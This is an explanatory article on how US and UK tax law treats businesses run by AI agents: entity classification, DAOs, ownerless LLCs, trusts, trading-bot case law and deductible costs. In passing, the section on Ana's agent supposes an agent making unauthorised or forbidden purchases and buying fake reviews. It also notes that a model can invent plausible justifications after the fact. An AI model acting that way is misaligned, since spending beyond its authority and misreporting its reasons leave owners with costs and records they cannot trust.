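In the first row, Ben owes tax as if he were a sole proprietor, as the Treasury explained in the Federal Register (1996). If a corporation owned the LLC instead, it would report the profit on its own Form 1120. In the second row, the partnership pays no income tax. It reports its profit on Form 1065 and each partner's share on a Schedule K-1, as the IRS (2025) explains in its guide to partnerships. The partners then report those shares on their own returns.

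In the third row, the corporation pays 21%, or $21,000. If it distributes the remaining $79,000 to Ben, its only shareholder, he owes another $11,850 at a 15% dividend tax rate, bringing the total to $32,850. Ben would avoid the second tax by leaving the money in the corporation, which is easy when an agent is constantly reinvesting it.

For every row in the table, a person has to sign. An officer signs the corporation's return, a partner signs the partnership's, and Ben signs his own. Either every member signs Form 8832, or an officer, manager or member signs it and declares under penalties of perjury that they have authority to make the election. The agent can fill in all these forms, but the signer has to be someone who can be punished for lying. If Ben has not looked at the business for a year, he will have to go through its records before he signs.

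Foreign companies have different defaults for US tax. A foreign company whose members all have limited liability is a corporation unless it elects otherwise, so if Ben used a British private limited company, it would start as a corporation. UK law has no similar election, and the company pays UK corporation tax on its profits even if it has only one shareholder.

### DAOs and their token holders

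A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that pools money under rules written in software. Members usually vote with tokens, and a program on a blockchain releases money from the treasury when enough of them approve. "Autonomous" refers to that program, which doesn't have to involve any AI. But members could vote to give an AI agent a budget and let it sell services or trade for the treasury.

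Many DAOs have no legal form. The accounting firm Alpine Mar notes that the IRS has issued no specific guidance on how to classify them, so the general rules apply. If the members carry on a business and divide its profits, they probably have a partnership, even if they did not intend to form one. In training slides, San José State University (2026) used DAOs without a legal form as an example of an accidental partnership, particularly where token holders share the economic results. A DAO whose tokens carry votes but no right to profits is harder to classify, because it is unclear whether the holders divide any profits.

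Members of a partnership of this kind can have to report income they never received. Suppose a DAO's agent makes a profit of $500,000 and the DAO keeps all of it in the treasury. An American with a right to 2% of the profits has $10,000 of income to report. The DAO may also have to send each partner a Schedule K-1, though it may know its partners only by their wallet addresses.

Two further rules could change the result. Under the first, an entity is domestic only if it is created or organised in the United States or under US law. *Are DAOs Tax Entities?! (Part 2)* argues that American programmers who write a DAO's code do not make it American, any more than an American lawyer who drafts a Swiss company's papers makes the company American. Under the second, a partnership is taxed as a corporation if investors can readily trade interests in it, unless nearly all its income is passive, such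 as interest and dividends. Many DAO tokens trade on exchanges, and income from selling services is not passive. If the DAO in the example were a domestic corporation, it would owe $105,000, and the token holder would owe nothing until the DAO paid something out or the holder sold the tokens at a gain.

A DAO can settle some of this by adopting a legal form. Wyoming lets a DAO register as an LLC, which is taxed as a partnership by default if it has several members. Since 2024 the state has also offered the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA. The DAO that governs Uniswap, software for exchanging crypto tokens, adopted this form on September 9, 2025, according to the Uniswap Foundation. The foundation had proposed the change in *Establish Uniswap Governance as “DUNI,” a Wyoming DUNA*, partly so that the DAO could sign contracts and meet any tax duties.

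The proposal shows how much tax may build up while a DAO has no legal form. According to the crypto news site DL News, the proposal set aside $16.5 million in Uniswap's own tokens for legal defence and tax compliance. The foundation planned to approach the IRS about back taxes, which it expected to be under $10 million. The proposal also budgeted $75,000 for a Wyoming firm, Cowrie, whose work would include preparing tax returns. The DAO therefore gained a named person to deal with the IRS, which an AI-run business most obviously lacks.

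A decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA) is not exempt from federal income tax just because its name includes "nonprofit". It must qualify for an exemption in the Internal Revenue Code, which is unlikely if it mainly runs a trading or sales agent. The classification rules treat a DUNA that claims an exemption as having elected to be a corporation. Other DUNAs can still make that election, and many have good reason to, because their members would otherwise risk being partners. If a DUNA elects to be a corporation, its members owe tax mainly on payments they receive, including pay for work they do for the DAO.

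### A company with no members

Every structure so far has had an owner. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, argues that state law already allows an LLC with no owner. A founder forms the LLC as its only member and has it adopt an operating agreement (the contract that governs its internal affairs) that requires it to do whatever a piece of software decides. The founder then transfers the software, and any machines it needs, to the LLC and withdraws. The LLC can still own property, make contracts and go to court, and no human has a say in its decisions.

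Matthew Scherer objects to the last step. According to Bayern, Scherer argues that an LLC without members is no longer an LLC, because New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", and that courts would reject the result as absurd anyway. Bayern replies that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute describes situations in which an LLC survives for a time without members. Virginia allows LLCs to start with no members and sets no default time limit for finding one.

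Under the uniform act that many states have copied, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can change this rule, because the act lists the dissolution rules that cannot be changed and this one is not on the list. Even if he is wrong, dissolution only begins the winding up of the company's affairs, which can take years.

Bayern has the stronger argument about the statutes' wording, but Scherer's point about their purpose is harder to dismiss. The statutes allow memberless LLCs mostly so that lawyers can keep "shelf" companies ready for a future owner, and Bayern accepts that these are different from a company that software runs indefinitely. A judge could easily decide that a legislature that allowed shelf companies did not mean to allow software-run ones. Lynn LoPucki also objects on policy grounds, writing that human survival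 may depend on rejecting Bayern's premises. But that is mainly an argument for changing the statutes, which Bayern agrees legislatures could do.

Bayern also offers alternatives in case courts insist that an LLC have members. The founder can create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and withdraw from both. Or the founder can pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 of them to vote against everything. The strangers would be members in name only, and the software would run the business. It is enough for one state to permit these arrangements, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the state where it was formed.

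### How the tax rules treat a company nobody owns

The classification rules cover entities with one owner or more, but not entities with none. An ordinary single-owner LLC is a disregarded entity until Bayern's founder withdraws from it, and under the regulations an entity keeps its default status until it elects another. But an LLC cannot meaningfully be "disregarded as an entity separate from its owner" when it has no owner whose return could include the profit.

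The two LLCs that own each other each have one owner, so both are disregarded by default. Each company's income therefore belongs on the other's return, and the rules, read literally, never identify a taxpayer. A court seems very unlikely to accept that result.

A founder could remove most of the uncertainty about the LLC's tax classification by filing Form 8832 before leaving. Once the founder leaves, the LLC has no member to sign the form, and perhaps no officer or manager either. After an LLC has elected to be taxed as a corporation, its classification "is not affected by any change in the number of members". That rule was surely written for companies that go from two members to one or from one to five, but its wording also fits a fall to zero. The LLC would file Form 1120 and pay 21% tax on its profit.

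Without an election, the IRS would probably still argue that the LLC is a corporation. The Code's definition of "person" includes associations and companies, and some corporations without owners already file corporate returns. For example, a nonprofit corporation that fails to qualify for exemption files Form 1120. This argument relies on analogy, however, and the regulations do not settle the question. If the IRS is right, the memberless LLC would owe $21,000 on a profit of $100,000, and there would be no shareholder to owe tax on a dividend. The total tax would therefore be lower than for Ben's corporation if it pays out its profit.

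The IRS could also argue that a founder who has formally left the LLC still owns it in substance if they can amend its operating agreement or draw money from it. The profit would then go on the founder's return.

### Trusts

The person who sets up a trust, called the grantor, transfers property to a trustee, who holds legal title and must use the property for the beneficiaries. Under the eCFR's *Trusts*, an ordinary trust exists to protect or conserve property for beneficiaries who are not partners in a business.

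Many AI agents do not fit this purpose. If the people behind a profit-making business put it in a trust, the tax rules classify the arrangement as a business entity, even if it is called a trust. A trust that owns an agent's software and collects a fixed licence fee could well be an ordinary trust. A trust whose trustee lets the agent find customers, hire contractors and reinvest the profits is more likely to be a business entity, which the rules for companies would classify as a corporation, a partnership or a disregarded entity.

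An ordinary trust files Form 1041. It pays tax on the income it keeps, and the beneficiaries generally pay tax on the income it distributes to them. Keeping income in the trust is expensive, because the top federal rate of 37% starts at about $16,000 of taxable income in 2026, compared with more than $600,000 for a single person.

The grantor trust rules, in sections 671 to 679 of the Code, override this when the grantor keeps too much control over the trust or benefit from it. The grantor owes tax on the trust's income if, for example, the grantor can take the property back, can choose who benefits from it, or may receive the income. Section 677 also covers income that the trust uses to meet the grantor's legal obligations. If a deployer set up the trust and it paid the deployer's overdue hosting bill, the deployer would therefore owe tax on the trust income used to pay it.

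The regulations give an example of how such a trust reports its income. Three companies liable for cleaning up polluted land each paid $1 million into a fund. The fund earned $75,000 of interest in six months, and each company had to report $25,000 of it, although the trustee held the money throughout. The trust only attached a statement of the figures to its Form 1041.

### Giving the agent away

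These rules help when a deployer claims to have given an agent away. Suppose the agent translates documents, makes $100,000 a year in profit and keeps the money in a wallet. The deployer signs a document that puts the agent and the wallet in trust for a literacy charity.

An off switch alone probably would not make the deployer the taxpayer, because a power to stop the agent from earning is different from a power to take its money. Where the wallet's balance goes after a shutdown matters more. If it returns to the deployer, the switch works as a power to revoke the gift, and the deployer would owe tax on the whole $100,000 each year, even in years when the deployer does not use the switch. The same is likely if the "off switch" is really an administrator's password that can also change where the agent sends its money.

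Keeping a share of the profit has a more predictable effect. A deployer entitled to 30% of a $100,000 profit has $30,000 of income. If the agent can decide how much to send, the deployer may be taxable on everything, because section 677 taxes a grantor on income that can be paid to them without the consent of someone who would lose by the payment. The agent has no stake in the money, so its approval would hardly count as that consent.

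Because the agent runs a business, the IRS might well refuse to treat the arrangement as an ordinary trust, and the grantor trust rules would then not apply. That would rarely help the deployer, because someone who can take back a business or draw its profits looks like an owner. Under the classification rules, owners report their share of the income on their own returns unless the entity is a corporation. In the UK, the 2005 Act similarly taxes a person who sets up a trust and can still benefit from it. This rule depends more on benefit than on control, so merely being able to switch the agent off would matter even less than in the US.

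Some deployers may skip the legal document and announce that the agent now owns itself. This transfers nothing, because software cannot receive a gift. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) covers a human legal agent who has complete charge of a property, rents it out without consulting anyone and sends the net profits to the principal. If nobody has created a legal trust, the principal must still file the return. A deployer who leaves an AI agent running and collects what it earns is in much the same position as that principal. The comparison is weaker if the deployer has destroyed every copy of the wallet's key except the agent's, because the deployer can no longer collect the profits.

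## How existing law treats algorithmic trading

Banks and private investors have let software trade for them for decades. A trading bot monitors prices, decides when to buy or sell, and sends orders to a broker without human approval. Such bots are the closest working precedent for an AI agent that earns money. US income tax has no special category for them, as Pierrefeu notes in *Taxation and Algo Trading*, a guide from a trading-software company.

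When a bot trades in an ordinary brokerage account, the account owner passes every part of the ordered test, so the gains are the owner's income. Taxpayers and the IRS have mostly argued about whether the owner is running a business. This determines which costs the owner can deduct and, indirectly, how much of a bad year's loss they can deduct.

### Investors and traders

US tax law classifies people who buy and sell securities for themselves as either investors or traders, and only traders count as being in business. The distinction goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Higgins v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1941). Higgins had managed his stocks, bonds and buildings for more than thirty years through offices in Paris and New York. He wanted to deduct the salaries and other costs of managing the securities, which came to more than $20,000 for 1932 and $16,000 for 1933. The Court refused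 the deduction because Higgins "merely kept records and collected interest and dividends", and neither the size of his holdings nor the amount of work involved obliged a court to call this a business.

The IRS's *Topic no. 429, Traders in securities* sets three conditions for trader status. The person must seek to profit from daily price movements, not from dividends, interest or long-term growth. The activity must be substantial, and the person must carry it on with continuity and regularity. The IRS also considers how long the person usually holds securities, how often and in what amounts they trade, how much time they spend trading, and how far they depend on trading for a livelihood.

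No statute sets a minimum number of trades, and the decided cases do not produce one either.

| Taxpayer and year | Trades | What mattered most | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer, 1987 | 1,569 | Average holding period of 439 days | Investor |
| Nelson, 2005 | 535 | Too few trading days, with week-long gaps | Investor |
| Endicott, 2008 | 1,543 | Trades on only 112 days, and no attempt to catch daily swings | Investor |
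| Poppe, 2003 | About 720 | Regular trading, with holding periods under a month | Trader |

Thomas Endicott's case is the most useful one for the owner of a bot. He bought shares and sold call options on them, which gave other people the right to buy the shares from him at a set price. He hoped the options would expire unused, leaving him with the price he had charged for them. Iowa State's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, in *Endicott v. Comr., T.C. Memo. 2013-199*, counts 204 trades on 75 days in 2006 and 303 trades on 99 days in 2007, before the busier year in the table. Endicott argued that every day he held an open option should count as a trading day. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Trader or investor?* (2014), the U.S. Tax Court replied that this would turn long-term option investors into high-frequency traders. For the same reason, the owner of a bot that monitors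 the market every second but rarely buys anything would not qualify as a trader.

In *William F. Poppe v. Commissioner* (2015), the U.S. Tax Court held that a New York high-school mathematics teacher qualified as a trader in 2003, though he lost the case for a reason unrelated to how he traded. The court accepted William Poppe's testimony that he traded during his two free periods each school day, spent four to five hours a day on research, and made about 60 trades a month. He had once been a stockbroker, and his trading income that year was almost four times his wages.

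### Deductions and the mark-to-market election

A trader can deduct running costs such as software, data feeds and computing, but an investor generally cannot. Congress suspended the deduction for most investment expenses from 2018 and permanently eliminated it in 2025, according to the accounting firm Andersen's *Deduct Me If You Can*. For both groups, commissions instead count toward the gain or loss on each trade.

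Trader status does not by itself change the treatment of losses. Traders and investors can both set capital losses against capital gains, but only $3,000 of any excess can reduce other income, such as wages, each year. The rest carries forward. They also both face the wash sale rule, which postpones a loss when the seller buys substantially the same security within 30 days before or after the sale. A bot that trades the same few stocks all day will trigger this rule constantly.

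Only a trader can avoid both limits, by making the mark-to-market election under section 475(f) of the Code. The trader then calculates gain or loss as if they had sold every security in the trading business at its market value on the last day of the year. The results are ordinary income or loss, so a net loss can offset wages without the $3,000 limit, and the wash sale rule no longer applies. However, the trader owes tax on gains from securities they haven't yet sold and loses the lower rate for long-term gains, though a bot that never holds a security for more than a year wouldn't qualify for that rate anyway.

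A trader must make the election before knowing how the year will turn out. For 2027, an individual's deadline is the due date of the 2026 return, in April 2027. Poppe lost because he could not prove that he had made the election properly. He said he had made it in 2003, but he had kept no copy of the form, and he filed that year's return in July 2005. By 2007 he was trading full time, and one account showed a loss of $1,086,790. Without a valid election or later gains to absorb it, a loss of that size would take about 360 years to deduct at $3,000 a year.

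The election covers securities and, separately, commodities, so the owner of a bot that trades crypto tokens must first work out whether the tokens fit either definition. *Can Virtual Currency Traders Elect into Special Rules?*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, discusses this question.

### A trading bot in a good year and a bad year

Suppose Cara, a single US resident with a salary of $165,000, runs a bot that trades shares. She pays $12,000 a year for software, market data and computing. In a good year, the bot gains $90,000 on its winning trades and loses $60,000 on its losing ones. In a bad year, it gains $60,000 and loses $90,000. The bot never holds shares for more than a few days and holds none at the end of December. No wash sales carry over into the next year, and Cara's top tax rate is 24% in both good and bad years.

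| | Investor | Trader without the election | Trader with the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good year: taxable amount | $30,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Good year: tax | $7,200 | $4,320 | $4,320 |
| Bad year: deduction from salary | $3,000 | $15,000 | $42,000 |
| Bad year: tax saved | $720 | $3,600 | $10,080 |
| Bad year: loss carried forward | $27,000 | $27,000 | $0 |

Cara made $18,000 after costs in the good year. As an investor, she cannot deduct the $12,000 of costs, so she owes tax on $30,000, and that tax comes to 40% of her actual profit. In the bad year she lost $42,000 in all. A trader who has made the election can deduct the whole loss at once. An investor can deduct $3,000 that year and carry $27,000 forward, but can never deduct the cost of the software.

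Wash sales would make the investor's position worse. If $4,000 of the good year's losses came from shares the bot sold in late December and bought back in early January, the investor would have a taxable gain of $34,000 that year and would have to wait to deduct the $4,000. The election removes this problem. It could also let Cara deduct up to 20% of her business profit, which would save her another $864 in the good year.

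### Whether the bot's trades count as Cara's activity

Cara can use the more favorable tax rules only if she qualifies as a trader, and she may never have placed an order herself. No court or tax authority appears to have ruled on whether trades that software chooses and places count towards trader status, and the IRS guidance does not mention software.

Practitioners have filled the gap with advice. The most detailed comes from Robert Green, an accountant who specialises in traders' taxes. His *How To Qualify For Trader Tax Status For Huge Savings* distinguishes a "canned" system, which the owner merely buys and switches on, from one the owner helped to create. Green says trades by a canned system do not help the owner qualify for trader tax status and may hurt, because the IRS could treat the owner like a customer who leaves most decisions to a broker. An owner who writes the code or sets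 the buy and sell signals, and leaves only the execution to the program, has a much better claim. Slides from his firm, GreenTraderTax (2021), take the same position and also exclude trades that a person copies from someone else.

Green also applies this reasoning to human managers, and says that trades by a hired investment adviser do not count. That is hard to reconcile with the U.S. Tax Court's *Mayer v. Commissioner* (1994). Frederick Mayer described his role as a manager of money managers. He employed eight, gave each sole discretion over part of the portfolio, and checked their reports every month. The court nevertheless wrote that "his trading was substantial, both in dollar amount and in number of trades". He lost because he wanted long-term growth and held shares for about a year on average. The court did not discuss whether the managers' trades were really his, and since he lost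 anyway, its remark did not decide the case. But in *Nelson*, as described in the Journal of Accountancy, the Tax Court later cited 1,136 as the fewest trades it had found substantial, which is the number in Mayer's account for 1988.

The U.S. Tax Court's older decision in *Adda, Fernand C. A. v. Comm* (1948) goes further. Adda, an Egyptian living in wartime France, had given his brother in New York full authority to trade commodities for him, and the brother made a net gain of $193,857.14 in 1941. At the time, the IRS could tax that gain only if Adda was engaged in a US business, and the court agreed that he was, "by his agent". The IRS would therefore have to explain why the brother's independent decisions put Adda in business but a program's decisions cannot do the same for Cara. It could answer that *Adda* arose under a different part of the statute and that the brother at least spent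 time on the trades.

The bot's trades probably count towards the volume and frequency of Cara's trading, because they are purchases and sales of her property, made with her money and on her instructions. Her case is weaker on time, which the IRS lists among the facts it considers. Poppe worked at his trading for hours a day. If Cara spends twenty hours a week testing and changing the bot's strategy, she has some evidence of time devoted to trading, but she has very little if she only pays for a subscription and checks the balance once a week.

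The owner of an AI agent that devises its own strategy fails Green's test, since the owner has neither written the code nor set the signals. The owner would then owe tax on all the agent's net gains and could deduct none of the cost of running it, so more autonomy could mean a higher tax bill on the same profit.

### Foreigners who trade through someone in the United States

Being in business helps Cara, but it can mean more tax for a foreigner. A foreign person with a US business owes US tax on the income connected with that business. Without one, a foreign person generally owes no US tax on gains from trading shares. After *Adda*, a foreigner who gave someone in New York discretion over an account risked being treated as having a US business.

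Congress largely removed that risk in 1966. Section 864(b)(2) of the Code contains two safe harbours for securities, with a matching pair for commodities. The first covers foreigners who trade through a resident broker or other independent legal agent and have no US office through which the trades take place. The second covers foreigners who trade for their own account, whether personally, through employees or through a legal agent, even if the employee or legal agent has discretion to decide what to buy. Dealers, who buy and sell securities with customers as a business, cannot use the second safe harbour.

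The statute does not mention software, but the own-account rule seems wide enough to cover it. If the bot is a tool, the foreign owner is trading personally, and even if a court somehow treated it as a legal agent, the rule would apply whatever discretion the bot had. The treatment of crypto is less certain here too, because the rule protects trading in securities and in commodities of a kind customarily traded on an organised exchange, and many tokens may be neither.

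### *YA Global* and the limits of the safe harbours

YA Global Investments was a Cayman Islands partnership with no employees. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Tax Court Holds That Non-US Fund Is Engaged in US Trade* (2023) describes it as the flagship fund of Yorkville Advisors, an American company that managed its money. The fund gave small public companies capital in return for shares, warrants, promissory notes and convertible debentures, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares. These companies often paid fees as well. Yorkville received 2% a year of the fund's gross assets plus 20% of its profits, according to the accounting firm Grant Thornton's *Tax Court rules on key foreign fund issues*.

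The fund argued that Yorkville was an independent service provider whose work did not count as the fund's own. The IRS proposed a very broad test, requiring only that Yorkville acted on the fund's behalf or for its benefit. Winston & Strawn's *IRS Victory in YA Global v. Commissioner* explains that the Tax Court rejected that test in November 2023 but still ruled for the IRS, using the Restatement (Third) of Agency. A principal can give new instructions while the work is under way, but a service provider's customer can give them only at the outset. The contract wording that settled the point, quoted by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, named Yorkville as the fund's "Agent and attorney-in-fact" and made its activities subject to the fund's control.

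The fund would have kept its exemption if attribution had been the only issue, because the safe harbour allows a fund to trade through a legal agent with full discretion. The fund lost because of what Yorkville did for it. The court treated the companies' fees as payment for services, not as part of the cost of their capital, according to Haynes Boone's *Tax Court Rules Offshore Lending Hedge Fund Is Engaged in a US*. The court also held that the fund was a dealer in securities. Ruiz, a commentator on the case, connects this to underwriting, meaning that the fund took securities from companies to resell to the public. The fund should therefore have withheld US tax on its foreign partners' shares of the income. The bill for 2006 to 2009 is $96.8 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Urges Upholding Foreign Investment Firm's $97 Million Bill* (2026).

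The fund filed its notice of appeal with the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit in April 2025 (Foley & Lardner, *YA Global Heads to Appeals Court Over Tax Court Ruling*, 2025). The IRS filed its brief in January 2026, and the fund replied in late February (Mondaq, 2026). In March, a private equity lobbying group warned the court that the decision would damage the US economy if it stands (Law360, *Ya Global Investments, et al v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*). The Third Circuit does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

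If the decision survives, it will matter to American companies that deploy AI agents for foreign clients. For example, a New Jersey company might run AI agents that negotiate loans and collect fees for a client abroad. The company can be the client's legal agent, although the software cannot. If a chat window lets the client redirect the work halfway through, the client has the power the Tax Court relied on, even if the company's terms describe it as a mere service provider.

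### Frequent traders in the UK

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, presumes that an individual who buys and sells shares is investing, which makes any profit a capital gain. To decide whether someone is instead trading, British courts use the "badges of trade", which include the number of transactions, the length of ownership and the way the person organises the activity.

Frequent transactions alone are weak evidence that an individual is carrying on a trade. In *Salt v Chamberlain* (1979), a research consultant had lost money over some 200 stock exchange transactions and wanted to set the loss against his other income. The High Court held that he was not trading. In *Ali v HMRC* (2016), a tribunal accepted that a pharmacist who day-traded shares alongside his main business was carrying on a trade, so he could use his losses. HMRC takes a similar view of tokens in its Cryptoassets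 Manual, where it expects an individual's buying and selling to be frequent, organised and sophisticated enough to amount to a financial trade only in exceptional circumstances.

A bot can easily trade often enough, and perhaps with enough sophistication, but no reported UK decision seems to settle whether its owner can rely on the bot's activity to qualify as a trader. Losses are again the main reason to seek that status, because a UK investor can set capital losses only against capital gains and has no equivalent of the American $3,000 allowance. Under an express UK rule, however, someone who personally spends less than ten hours a week on average on a trade can normally set no more than £25,000 of its losses against other income in a year. The owner of a fully automatic bot could therefore qualify as a trader and still be subject to that cap.

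The UK's counterpart to the American safe harbours is its investment manager exemption. It lets a foreign fund use a British manager without owing UK tax on the trades, if the manager is independent and meets certain other conditions. The government extended the exemption to many cryptoassets in 2022, so the tax position of a foreign owner of a crypto bot is clearer in the UK than in the US.

### From trading to selling services

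The rule about whose income it is also applies to AI agents that sell services, so Ana owes tax on her agent's sales just as Cara does on her bot's gains. The distinction between investors and traders mostly does not carry over. It exists because managing your own savings is not a business, but Ana has customers, so she can show that she runs a business without making 720 sales a year or trying to profit from daily price movements. Higgins could deduct the costs of renting out his buildings because the government accepted that the rentals were a business, and the Court approved splitting his office costs between the buildings and the securities. If Ana's agent also invests her spare cash, she will probably have to split the bill for the AI model in the same way and lose the deduction for the investing part.

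Some of traders' tax advantages also do not apply to people whose agents sell services. A trader's gains are free of self-employment tax, which funds Social Security and Medicare, but income from services normally is not. The mark-to-market election is of no use to a business that holds no securities. A foreigner whose agent sells translations to Americans cannot use the trading safe harbours, because they protect only people who trade for their own account.

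Who owes tax on a trading bot's trades is easy to determine partly because the broker reports the account holder's sales to the IRS. When an agent receives stablecoins in its own wallet, there may be no third party to report the transactions.

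## Working out the taxable profit: the owner's work and the agent's costs

Ana's design agent takes in $100,000 in a year, all of which is her gross income. It spends $30,000: $12,000 on model use, $10,000 on human contractors who correct and finish designs, $6,000 on advertising, and $2,000 on a purchase Ana never wanted. If she can deduct everything, she owes tax on $70,000. The figures below are for federal tax in 2026 and assume she is single and has no other income.

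### What counts as a business expense

Section 162 of the Code allows a deduction for "all the ordinary and necessary expenses" of carrying on a trade or business. The Code doesn't define a trade or business, so CALI's textbook turns to *Commissioner v. Groetzinger* (1987), in which the Supreme Court held that a full-time gambler was in business but that not every profit-making activity is a business. Under the Court's test, a person must take part in the activity continuously and regularly, mainly to make money. Ana is in business under this test even if she rarely looks at what the agent is doing, just as shop owners are when they leave the shop to a manager.

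A cost is "necessary" if it is appropriate and helpful to the business, which is easy to show. It is harder to show that a cost is "ordinary". In *Welch v. Helvering*, as summarised by Freeman Law, a man repaid the debts of his bankrupt former employer to improve his standing and credit. The Supreme Court refused the deduction in 1933 because people in business do not ordinarily pay someone else's debts. An ordinary cost does not have to be frequent, though, and Justice Cardozo gave the example of the cost of a lawsuit that a business might face once in a lifetime.

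Section 162 does not require the taxpayer to approve each cost, so Ana can deduct purchases the agent made without her approval. She is more likely to have trouble with proof, because the taxpayer generally has to show that a deduction is allowable. The National Taxpayer Advocate (2015), who heads an independent office within the IRS, counted 99 court decisions on business expenses in the year to May 2015. The IRS won 57 outright, taxpayers won 11, and the rest were split. These figures cover only disputes that reached a judge, but they suggest that it is risky to wait until a dispute has begun to look for receipts.

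### The model, the contractors and the advertising

The $12,000 for model use looks like an ordinary running cost if Ana is buying a service and not an asset. The fullest analysis, *No Need to Reboot*, by four tax advisers at the accounting firm KPMG (Plowgian, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), applies regulations that the Treasury issued in January 2025 on "cloud transactions". The regulations treat a transaction as a service when it gives a customer on-demand access over a network to hardware, software or similar resources. A customer who sends prompts to a model gets this kind of access, usually at a fixed price for a given amount of text in and out, and never receives the model itself.

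Fine-tuning, which means training a copy of the model further on the customer's own data, is harder to classify. It produces a new file of numerical weights. Plowgian and colleagues accept that this file is valuable property, but point out that the customer often cannot own it, possess it or move it to another host. A right to income from using the file is not enough to make it the customer's property, so they expect the whole arrangement to count as a service too.

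The regulations were written for international tax, and the KPMG analysis covers the character and source of payments, not deductions. The analysis still gives Ana a good argument for deducting the whole fee in the year she uses the service. A fee for a service used up during the year is normally deductible that year, whereas the cost of an asset she will own for several years may have to be spread. Her argument could be weaker if her contract let her keep the fine-tuned file and take it elsewhere.

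Ana must also leave out any personal use. If a quarter of the model bill went on planning her holidays and answering her private email, $3,000 of it would be a living expense, and losing that deduction would add about $690 to her tax. This mistake is easy to make when the agent charges everything to one account, so separate accounts are worth having. UK law allows only costs incurred "wholly and exclusively" for the trade, but a British owner could likewise deduct the identifiable business part of the bill.

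Section 162 allows a deduction for reasonable pay for "personal services actually rendered". The contractors' $10,000 is therefore deductible only if the agent hired real people who did the work at a reasonable price, and Ana may have to send forms reporting what it paid them. The $6,000 of advertising is the easiest cost to defend, though any part spent on political messages is not deductible.

Section 162 bars deductions for bribes, many other illegal payments and most fines, even if they help the business. If the agent bought fake reviews and Ana had to pay a $1,500 government penalty, she could not deduct it. She might be able to deduct money she repaid to customers if the court order or settlement identified it as restitution.

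### Hobbies, start-up costs and software

Section 183 of the Code limits deductions for activities that people do not carry on for profit. Congress permanently removed the deduction for most hobby expenses in 2025, so someone who runs an agent as a hobby can owe tax on its receipts and be able to subtract almost nothing except the cost of any goods sold. The IRS considers whether the owner runs the activity in a businesslike way, how much time and effort they put in, and whether the activity has made money before. A profit in three of five years usually creates a presumption that the activity is carried on for profit.

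Ana's $70,000 profit makes a challenge unlikely, but an individual who owned a loss-making shop like Andon Market would be at greater risk. The regulations accept that an owner who puts in few hours may still want a profit if competent and qualified people run the business. An agent isn't a person, so its owner would have to argue by analogy.

Spending before the business opens follows separate rules. A new owner can normally deduct up to $5,000 of these start-up costs in the first year and must spread the rest over 180 months. The $5,000 limit is reduced if the costs exceed $50,000. If Ana had spent $8,000 on model use while testing the agent and then opened in July, she could deduct $5,000 that year, plus $100 for six months' share of the other $3,000. The same $8,000 spent after opening would probably be deductible at once.

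Equipment usually lasts longer than a year, so its cost would normally be deducted over several years through depreciation. But the 2025 tax law permanently restored an immediate deduction for most business equipment acquired after January 19, 2025. A $3,500 computer that Ana buys only to run the agent should qualify. She can also elect to treat many items costing up to $2,500 each as current expenses.

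The same law lets businesses deduct the cost of software development in the United States immediately from 2025. For tax years from 2022 to 2024, they had to spread development costs over five years for domestic work and fifteen for foreign work. The fifteen-year rule still applies.

This rule could affect an owner whose agent hires the cheapest programmer it can find. If the contractors' $10,000 had paid for a developer in Poland to write new code for the agent, Ana could deduct only $333 in the first year, because the cost is spread over fifteen years starting at the midpoint of that year. She could deduct the same fee in full that year if the developer were in Ohio. Designers who correct logos are not developing software, wherever they live, and Ana probably isn't either when she writes instructions for a model that someone else built.

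### The purchase Ana never wanted

The tax treatment of the $2,000 depends on what the agent bought and why the money is gone. Suppose first that it paid for a year's use of a 3D-modelling program, although Ana sells only flat logos. The IRS could argue that a useless program is not "helpful" and that she had no purpose in buying it. Ana could answer that she told the agent to buy what the designs needed, and that businesses often waste money on bad software. Her argument is better, since courts do not usually disallow a cost just because it turned out to be a mistake, and few would if a human assistant had made the mistake.

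Whether she had forbidden the purchase should make little difference, because an employee's unauthorised order for the office is still the employer's cost once the employer has to pay for it. Her response to the purchase matters more. If the seller offers a refund and she ignores it, she has chosen to bear the cost, and her reason for bearing it starts to look personal. If she expects a refund, she should not deduct the money yet. If she deducts it and the refund arrives a year later, she will generally have to report the refund as income.

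Suppose instead that the agent paid a fraudulent supplier that delivered nothing. Section 165 of the Code allows a deduction for business losses, including theft, normally in the year the owner discovers the theft and once there is no reasonable prospect of getting the money back. A theft loss like this is worth less to Ana than an expense because it normally reduces income tax but not self-employment tax. The self-employment rules leave out most gains and losses on property other than goods for sale.

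Ana cannot deduct the cost of a sofa that the agent bought and she keeps in her living room. This is personal spending, even if the agent labelled it "client hospitality".

| What the $2,000 was | Ana's total federal tax | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Business expense | $14,343 | $460 |
| Deductible theft loss | $14,611 | $192 |
| Personal purchase | $14,803 | $0 |

Even the most favorable tax treatment recovers less than a quarter of the money, so an owner whose agent makes many such purchases should put more effort into capping the agent's spending than into arguing over the tax.

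In practice, records separate these cases. An agent can log every order as it makes it, and Ana's files may well be better than those of most small businesses. But a language model can also write a plausible business reason for almost any purchase after the fact, so an explanation generated during an audit is weak evidence. A supplier's invoice, a payment record and a reason logged before the purchase are much stronger evidence, especially if Ana reviewed them during the year.

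### Self-employment tax

Self-employed people pay self-employment tax in addition to income tax. The IRS's *Topic no. 554, Self-employment tax*, gives the rate as 12.4% for Social Security plus 2.9% for Medicare, a total of 15.3%. The tax applies to 92.35% of the profit, an adjustment that roughly matches the treatment of employees, whose employers pay half the equivalent tax. In 2026 the Social Security part applies only to the first $184,500 of earnings, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Social Security Wage Base Rising to $184,500 for 2026* (2025), and Ana earns far less than that.

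On a profit of $70,000, the self-employment tax is 70,000 × 0.9235 × 0.153, or $9,891. Ana can deduct half of this when she works out her income tax.

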